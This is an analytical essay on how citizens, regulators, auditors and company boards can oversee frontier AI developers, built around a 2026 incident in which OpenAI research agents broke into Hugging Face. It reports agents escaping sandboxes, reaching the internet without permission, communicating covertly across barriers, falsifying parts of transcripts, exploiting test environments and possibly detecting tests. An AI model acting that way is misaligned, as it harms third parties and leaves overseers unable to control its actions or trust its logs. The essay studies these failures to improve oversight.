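The people who write a public forum's questions have considerable power over its conclusions. Meta asked its forums on generative AI questions such as how open a chatbot should be with users and how long the company should keep their data. Participants could answer all of these thoughtfully without discussing whether Meta should build a more powerful model. The AI that summarises participants' answers can also distort them. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist of 25 frontier models, whose answers often reflected values more extreme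 than those of the average respondent in an 88-country survey. She suggests having several models debate each other to create a record of their disagreements, although a few companies would still control all of them.

Separating the organiser from the party with a stake in the result gives some protection. In Cambridge, the council, not Harvard, wrote the board's instructions, although the mayor was openly hostile to Harvard. Frazier's proposal would let outsiders put a text before his proposed council by collecting signatures, but a government centre would still vet the submissions and the training materials. No question is neutral, so the practical remedy is to let opponents propose their own questions and experts, and to publish what the organisers left out.

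### People abroad

Most of the people affected by AI are not American voters, so even a perfectly informed American electorate would not include them. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion article from the campaign group Eumans, argues that a handful of companies and two governments set the terms for everyone. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at about 5. It says that many middle-sized powers want a say in standards but lack the computing power to build rival models.

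A global assembly is meant to fill this gap. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe one already being set up, at first for climate policy, and Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. Bogiatzis-Gibbons points out that giving a say to everyone affected by an AI system is difficult because it is hard to establish who they are and how strongly it affects them, and both may change quickly. Choosing members by lot from the whole world avoids this problem but treats everyone as equally affected. Tang concedes that even if the assembly had 10,000 members, most people would never be invited, so she wants local meetings open to anyone alongside it.

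The larger difficulty is that if a global assembly allotted seats by population, they would not match countries' power over AI. Of 1,000 seats, about 350 would go to people from China and India and only about 40 to Americans, whose country has three-quarters of the computing capacity. That would be fair by headcount, but a slowdown would mostly constrain developers subject to American law, and American legislators answer to voters whom the other 960 members do not represent.

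## How overseers find out what developers are doing

Citizens and legislators can set goals for AI, but they cannot tell whether developers meet those goals without knowing what happens on private servers. Political scientists have studied a similar problem inside government. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways for a legislature to watch the agencies that carry out its laws. In "police patrol" oversight, the legislature, on its own initiative, checks a sample of an agency's work for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to inspect an agency's decisions and complain about them, and it acts on their complaints.

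Critics thought Congress neglected oversight because it carried out few regular inspections, or patrols. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that legislators sensibly prefer to rely on alarms raised by others. Legislators on patrol spend a lot of time examining conduct that nobody objects to, and they still miss any violation outside their sample. With alarms, other people do most of the searching at their own expense, and legislators get the credit for fixing the problems those people find.

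An alarm needs someone who can notice the fire, though. People who live near a factory can smell its smoke, but outsiders cannot see what a model does during training or internal testing. If it harms them, they may not know whose model it was. Overseers of frontier AI therefore probably need more patrols than McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress needed. The available instruments differ mainly in who has to act first:

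| Instrument | Patrol or alarm | Who has to act first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator (an outsider working inside the developer) | Continuous patrol | The evaluator | The developer can narrow or end the access |
| Licensed auditor | Regular patrol | Whoever commissions the audit | The auditor may need the developer's custom |
| Incident report | Alarm | The developer | Staff must recognise the incident and admit it |
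| Whistleblower | Alarm | An insider | Speaking up can end a career |
| Victim's complaint | Alarm | An outsider | The harm has already happened |
| Official request for information | Usually follows an alarm | A prosecutor, regulator or legislature | Officials must know what to ask for |

### What OpenAI saw, and when it understood

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble about eight weeks before anyone there understood that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026.

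In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, and one agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using such a board. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later, on 11 July.

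Hugging Face detected the attack first. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, having already reported it to the police, but did not know who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that day without realising that its own models had carried it out. On 19 July OpenAI discovered an attack on its own systems and began cancelling the affected credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help cancel some Hugging Face credentials found in the investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it already had. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were dealing with the same incident, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

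OpenAI therefore made the connection because the victim raised the alarm. It might have done so anyway, since its staff were already investigating by the 19th, but a victim with weaker security might have noticed nothing. OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight makes it easy to judge the decision of 27 June too harshly. To judge it fairly, an overseer would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

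Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. In terms of the control loop, OpenAI had the observation but failed at the comparison, because nobody who could interpret the information and stop the evaluation had worked out what it meant as a whole.

### What the outside investigators could see

By 29 July, OpenAI (2026) had announced that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, would assess how the models had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data.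 They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of agents' work.

The investigators had more access than outsiders usually get, but they could not read all the material. They had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, though METR itself says such agents are often unreliable. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the model they used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, so even an overseer who receives every log may be reading some false entries.

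The terms also left out the decisions that matter most for oversight. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why nobody acted in May and why staff let the evaluation continue in June.

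### The UN panel and its critics

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly had set up the year before, published a brief on the incident. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research. The panel offers governments options but makes no recommendations. It observes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Anthropic's experience supports this. The company apparently needed OpenAI's disclosure to prompt it to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

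The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), presents the lack of basic cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson of the incident. Its graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think this concern gets far too much attention. They object that describing what the agents wanted or caused shifts the blame from the company to its product, and argue that ordinary liability for corporate misconduct would be reason enough to act.

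The dates partly support them, since people at OpenAI saw the signs and let the work continue. But OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their test environment, so better security at the boundary would not have removed the behaviour. An overseer would need much the same evidence under either reading: the training records, the alerts, and the names of those who decided how to respond to them. A lawsuit can force a company to produce such records, but usually only after someone has suffered harm.

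### Rules on reporting incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if it poses an imminent threat, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. That duty is valuable because the July attack came from internal use.

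In November 2026 the state published recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered, drawn up with four outside experts. One is to cut the 15 days to 48 hours, CalMatters reports. The timeline of the OpenAI incident gives some idea of what this would change. Suppose the alert of 27 June had been reportable:

| Date from which the deadline runs | Report due after 15 days | Report due after 48 hours |
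|---|---|---|
| 27 June (alert) | 12 July, a day after the attack began | 29 June, twelve days before it |
| 20 July (OpenAI makes the connection) | 4 August | 22 July, a day after OpenAI told the public |

The shorter deadline would have given the state a warning only if the June alert counted as an incident, and under SB 53 it probably didn't. The law covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Staff who had decided that an evaluation could safely continue would have been unlikely to report the alert under that definition. So the proposal to expand which incidents must be reported seems more important than the new deadline, though CalMatters' summary does not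 include its wording.

A wider definition would bring in more false alarms, and a report written within two days will contain guesses. Under European data-protection law, companies must normally notify the regulator of a breach within 72 hours but can supply the details later in stages. An AI rule could work the same way, with a short notice first and a full account once the company understands what happened.

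The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, these duties apply only once a provider places a model on the market, and an internal research model that OpenAI had never released carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. A reporting duty that starts at release won't cover harm from earlier testing.

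Mandatory reports also depend on staff being willing to write down their own mistakes. In aviation, the United States addressed this in 1976 by having NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collect confidential reports of near misses. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports promptly. AI has no equivalent on that scale. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log such episodes systematically and submit the worst to deeper investigation. Such a log would have given someone a chance to connect the sighting in May with the alert in June.

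The public may not see what is reported to the state. The California Legislature exempted incident reports, internal-risk assessments and employees' reports from the state's public-records law, although the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Regulators can act on confidential reports, but voters who never see those reports cannot judge whether the regulators acted well.

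### Insiders and investigators

Employees can report dangers that their company does not. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff who report certain dangers or violations of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The law protects only employees whose work involves managing the risk of critical incidents, so a cloud engineer who happens to discover a danger might not be covered.

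The November recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees. Jacob Coxon, for instance, resigned from Anthropic in September before warning that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". He may never have needed legal protection, because he gave an opinion about the industry rather than disclosing a particular incident, but others who speak after leaving might. The change would also help outside evaluators, who work inside a developer without being its employees.

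Whistleblowing helps most when someone knows about a danger and a superior wants it kept quiet. But according to public accounts of the OpenAI incident, the people who saw the early signs did not realise what they had seen, so they did not know there was anything to report.

Officials can also demand information directly. Fifteen American states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and in August Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence. California's attorney general sued the company in November. These tools are strong because refusing a lawful demand has consequences, but they are slow, and officials used them against OpenAI only after it had identified itself as the source of the attack. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wants a law requiring companies to publish, without being asked, what their engineers told agents to do and what the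 agents did. Full publication would probably expose unfixed weaknesses, but companies could give a regulator the same records in confidence.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same promise for his company. An embedded evaluator is the closest thing to a permanent patrol. Someone who attends ordinary meetings and sees ordinary alerts might have heard about the May sighting that month, whereas METR's team arrived more than two weeks after the attack.

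A promise to give evaluators access like an employee's is still vague, because employees at a large company see very different things and most cannot read every training record. It also matters who can cancel the access. An evaluator who loses access when relations sour is less independent than one with a multi-year contract for access.

METR's earlier work suggests how overseers might be paid and what they might publish. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The two sides agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR says the cuts included nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. In an earlier study of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the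 companies decided which non-public evidence could appear but had no editorial control, according to METR. An overseer can work under either arrangement, but in both the developer decides which of its secrets to make public.

METR acknowledges in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. These considerations affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions. Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Even honest evaluators face this pressure when they can enter only by invitation.

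Employee-level access doesn't give an evaluator power to stop anything. The on-call staff could have overruled an evaluator who objected on 27 June.

The federal government does not require such access. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord technology executives signed with Trump in September provides for internal and external auditors but is voluntary. In early December, members of Congress were discussing mandatory incident reports and continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, but they had not agreed on which ideas to put in a bill.

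### Licensed auditors

California has gone further towards creating a profession of AI auditors. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It requires the state to certify independent verification organisations, private bodies that can test AI models, by January 2028. Its companion, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on both.

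These laws mainly determine who may call themselves an auditor. SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that provision to satisfy opponents. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes proposals to bring back compulsory audits in a stricter form, covering training, development and deployment. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting them choose their own.

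California's recommendations would require auditors to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to a summary in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This requirement would have mattered in August, when OpenAI could remove material from METR's report. The recommendations also include a power to order emergency shutdowns, but they are not binding until the legislature acts.

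### Who should pay the auditor

A randomised trial in India tested whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor, although it studied factories rather than AI developers. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. An auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the factory as a client.

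The researchers randomly put 233 of 473 factories under new rules for two years. The other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Under the new rules, the regulator's partners assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers later repeated the measurements at some of the sites. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

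Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from hiring better people.

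Emissions from the factories under the new rules also fell, by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other factories. This average drop was modest and came mostly from the worst polluters. Accurate information was apparently enough to make some owners pollute less, because the regulator could now punish them.

The trial is good evidence for California's idea of assigning auditors rather than letting developers shop for a friendly one. But the reforms were introduced together, so the trial cannot show what random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements and the bonuses for accuracy. The same economists later found that extra inspections do little good if they go to the wrong places. In a 2018 study, they arranged for many more inspections of randomly chosen factories in Gujarat, and average pollution barely changed. Inspectors using their own judgement had already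 been visiting the worst offenders.

Two features of the Gujarat trial would be hard to copy for AI. An engineer can check an auditor's reading by putting a second probe in the chimney, but evaluators disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and plenty of auditors. AI has a handful of frontier developers and few organisations with the skill to examine them, so the state might end up assigning the same three or four auditors in rotation. It could still pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat a sample of their tests. The repeat tests may be the most useful of the Gujarat reforms for AI, because they give auditors a reason to be accurate even in an industry where everyone knows each other.

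### Boeing's delegated checkers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees carry out many safety checks on its behalf. The manufacturers have specialists and data that the agency could not afford to duplicate. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software that Boeing had added to the model repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

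A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which about four in ten employees in this role reported having felt undue pressure.

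The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, but it relied for its facts on people whose careers depended on Boeing. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the people who check on its behalf and by strengthening manufacturers' duty to disclose critical safety information.

An embedded evaluator works for a separate organisation, which is an improvement on Boeing's arrangement. Part of the advantage disappears if that organisation depends on the developer for access, computing credits or future work. The Boeing case also suggests that evaluators should be able to report directly to the regulator, because the four employees understood the simulator result but it never reached the people who could have used it.

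### What disclosure costs

Developers have legitimate reasons for keeping some things secret, since details of how a company trains its models are very valuable to competitors. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than a hundred verbatim extracts from agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, and METR paraphrased some of the others. Readers lost some of the evidence but could still follow the argument. Letting a regulator see the full version, as California proposes, removes the developer's control over what the overseer knows and still protects the developer's secrets, provided the regulator can keep them.

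Disclosure can also create security problems. An incident report may describe a weakness that other companies have not yet fixed, and an attacker could steal the account of any evaluator who has an employee's access. The danger is plausible, since agents in the July incident read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises, as METR did, and by delaying publication of technical details. Neither precaution justifies a delay in telling a regulator that something has gone wrong.

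The burden on small companies depends on which companies the law covers. METR's investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, not counting anyone's time. SB 53 treats a frontier developer as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million. The credits would be 0.08 per cent of a year's revenue for a company at that threshold, but 8 per cent for a start-up with revenue of $5 million. The November recommendations would make each audit more expensive by adding a surcharge to auditors' fees to pay for a public computing cluster.

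Most start-ups would escape these costs if the rules covered only frontier models, because training one takes far more money than they have. The governor's office has not made the scope of the rules entirely clear. It promised baseline standards for all AI developers, while the UA.News summary refers to major developers of advanced models. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a well-funded laboratory can train a powerful model before it has sold anything. SB 53 therefore requires incident reports from every developer whose models pass a threshold of computing power, whatever its revenue, and reserves some of the heavier paperwork for large companies.

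## Who inside an AI company can stop a project

Information about a dangerous model does little good unless it reaches someone with stop authority, the recognised power to halt a training run, a release or a running system. Far fewer people in an AI company can order a halt than can advise one, and some who formally had that power have found that they could not enforce their decisions.

### From a test result to the board

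The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out who decides at each step. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, so the details may change.

Suppose testers find that a new model can break into many well-defended systems without human help. They write a report on the model's capabilities, and a second report covers the safeguards. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior employees whom the company's leadership appoints. The group may recommend releasing the model, adding safeguards or waiting. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and may reject the recommendation. A committee of the board can demand information and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

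| Who | Power over the release | Who may overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Advise | The Safety Advisory Group and executives |
| Safety Advisory Group | Advise | The chief executive |
| Chief executive | Approve or stop | The safety committee and the board |
| Safety and Security Committee | Require safeguards or stop | The board of the OpenAI Foundation, whose committee it is |
| Company board | Reverse the decision or dismiss the chief executive | The OpenAI Foundation, by replacing directors |

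Nobody below the chief executive can stop a release he wants. The bodies above him can, but they learn about the model mostly from him and his staff. Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) gives an example from 2022, when Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased model in India without the safety board's approval, and a director heard about it from an employee in a corridor.

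Anthropic's 2024 rules let two people, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", decide whether to go ahead. They had to tell the board and the company's outside trustees their decision first, but did not need permission. Requiring two people to agree is safer than relying on one, although the officer has so far been a co-founder, with much the same stake in the company as the chief executive.

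### What safety frameworks promise

Both sets of rules are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind uses similar "critical capability levels".

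A framework makes it harder for a company to change a threshold after an unwelcome result, because the company has already published it. But the company can still change it, and OpenAI's framework lets the company relax some requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Frameworks also deal mainly with a model's capabilities. The alert that reached OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June concerned what agents were already doing, and the staff had to judge for themselves whether that was bad enough to stop an evaluation.

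Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once contained the firmest commitment in the industry, a promise dating from 2023 to pause training if the company's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

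The argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to careless ones, which could well be true. But under the old rule, an outsider needed to ask only whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were ready. The new rule also depends on the size of Anthropic's lead, which Anthropic itself judges. If every developer adopted the same exception, none would have to pause in a close race, when they are most likely to cut corners.

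The company did not need any outsider's consent to repeal its own promise. Under the 2024 rules, the chief executive and the scaling officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the trustees.

### Three lines of defence

Banks have long divided the job of checking risky decisions into three "lines of defence". Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). The researchers and product managers who create a risk form the first line, and they must keep that risk within limits. Risk and safety specialists form the second line, which sets the limits and challenges the first line's judgement. Internal auditors form the third. They check whether the other two lines are doing their jobs, and they report to the board rather than to the managers they audit.

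At OpenAI, the staff running an evaluation would be in the first line and the Safety Advisory Group in the second. An internal auditor would ask who closed alerts like the one in June and whether anyone compared them with one another, but would not decide whether that alert was serious. Internal auditors usually cannot stop anything, but they give the board a source of information that does not pass through the chief executive.

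JPMorgan Chase had risk managers, auditors and a board committee in 2012, but its risk limit failed to restrain traders in one office. When they exceeded the limit, the bank raised it temporarily and then adopted a new formula that cut the measured risk by about half. The trades eventually lost more than $6 billion. An AI company's safety framework can fail in the same way if the people it constrains choose the tests.

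### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors used the board's strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They explained only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They sat on the board of the charity that controlled the business, and their duty was to its mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors.

Microsoft had no seat on the board but had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. It offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Many employees also stood to lose a lot of money if a pending share sale, which valued the company at about $86 billion, fell through. Altman returned within five days, and three of the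 four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

There is only thin evidence that Altman's dismissal from OpenAI was a failed attempt to stop dangerous AI. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired, concluded in 2024 that the old board had acted within its authority. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about safety or the pace of development. Former directors have since testified that Altman misled them, according to Fortune's (2026) coverage of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk lost in May 2026.

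The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not run OpenAI without the people who wanted him back, and giving the staff almost no reasons made this harder. Still, dismissing a chief executive is a very blunt way to control a project. An order to hold one model for a month would have given employees much less cause to revolt, and a board that can issue such an order can control a project without putting the whole company at risk.

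### The conditions set by two attorneys general

OpenAI's board, or at least a committee connected to it, now has that narrower power. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have gone to court to block the change, but they agreed not to, subject to conditions.

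The company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee, which remains a committee of the foundation, can require safeguards for a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own framework would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's board. The foundation had a year, until October 2026, to ensure that at least two of its directors did not serve on the company's board. OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

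These are the most democratic parts of OpenAI's structure, since voters elect the attorneys general of both states. The overlap between the boards weakens them, because directors who sit on both are largely supervising themselves. Two independent members can object but can't outvote the rest. The explicit power to halt applies to releases, but the attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI had never released. The committee might be able to use its power to require safeguards on internal testing, but that is a less certain basis for stopping an evaluation at short notice.

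### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has a trust where OpenAI has a foundation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files to sell shares to the American public, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial stake. The Trust elects and can remove four of the seven directors. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, and Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank.

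The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). To stop a project, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and those directors would then have to overrule the managers. That may take too long to delay a release due next week. Anthropic expects the Trust to focus on long-term issues, such as whether leaders have an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first.

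An empty board seat can remove the Trust's majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous author, records that in early October the Trust had filled only three of its four seats. The other three directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, the company's president; and an investors' representative. If the board had split three to three, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote.

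The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the Trust elected both members of the board's safety and risk committee. They are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that nominates directors. Stock-exchange rules normally require independent directors on that committee, but they exempt companies controlled by a single holder or group.

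Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the share. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* adds that the share lapses only after the number of founders in the arrangement has stayed below three for 90 days and another 450 days have passed.

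It is less clear whether the founders could override the Trust. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that they can if the employees side with them. The company certificate in force before the listing gave them no way to do this, according to loops, but the agreement that governs the Trust is not public. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it did say that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If thezvi is right, an alliance like the one that brought Altman back could legally override the Trust at Anthropic.

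Some rivals have no comparable check. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin jointly control a majority at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. These founders can replace directors who disagree with them.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

Developers stopped or shelved work several times in 2026. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Anthropic described its halts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

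| What stopped | Trigger | Who decided | Length | What the public learned | Could an outsider have forced it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of its latest models for deployment, August | The aftermath of the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The company announced the pause on 18 August | No |
| OpenAI's training and tool use with its most capable models, September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | OpenAI | 11 days | The company disclosed the pause within days, and its end three weeks late | No |
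| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI | Open-ended | The press reported it on 28 September | No |
| Anthropic's outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Followed the discovery that Claude models had broken into real organisations during evaluations | Anthropic | Several weeks for the training environments | The company published a post on 31 August | No |

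A "No" in the last column means no outsider had a standing right to order the halt, though a court might eventually have ordered one.

The September pause ended on 1 October. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's admission that agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

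The public heard about the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses from their pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI therefore decided when to stop, what to fix, whether the fixes were good enough and when to tell people.

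The stops seem to have been more than public relations, because they interrupted expensive work at companies in close competition, and Anthropic made its halts months after it had dropped its formal pledge. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a test result can override a release date. But the other three stops followed actual break-ins or escapes, and the same managers could have chosen differently each time. The accounts of the September pause attribute it to "OpenAI" and name no person who could explain why 11 days were enough.

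### Pressure from Anthropic's new shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, opening at $111.50. Investors had paid $83 a share in the offering, which raised $81.3 billion and was the largest on record. The worry is that investors who paid that much will want growth and will punish managers who delay a model.

Ordinary shareholders have little formal power to stop a project. Their voting shares together carry 49.9 per cent of the votes against the founders' 50.1, and they have no say over the directors whom the Trust elects. Jarvis (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, notes that the company warns voting shareholders they may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. Anthropic also tells them that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense. Disclosing this in the filing gives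 the company a better defence if they sue over a pause.

Anthropic must also be candid about unflattering facts in its IPO filing, because securities law punishes misleading statements to investors. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the company conceded in a draft that its models' possible awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that the company also acknowledged that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

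Anthropic's spending commitments put more pressure on the company than shareholders' votes do. It has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. Unless revenue grows, the payments due within 12 months would take all of it, and the full commitments would take about 13 years of revenue.

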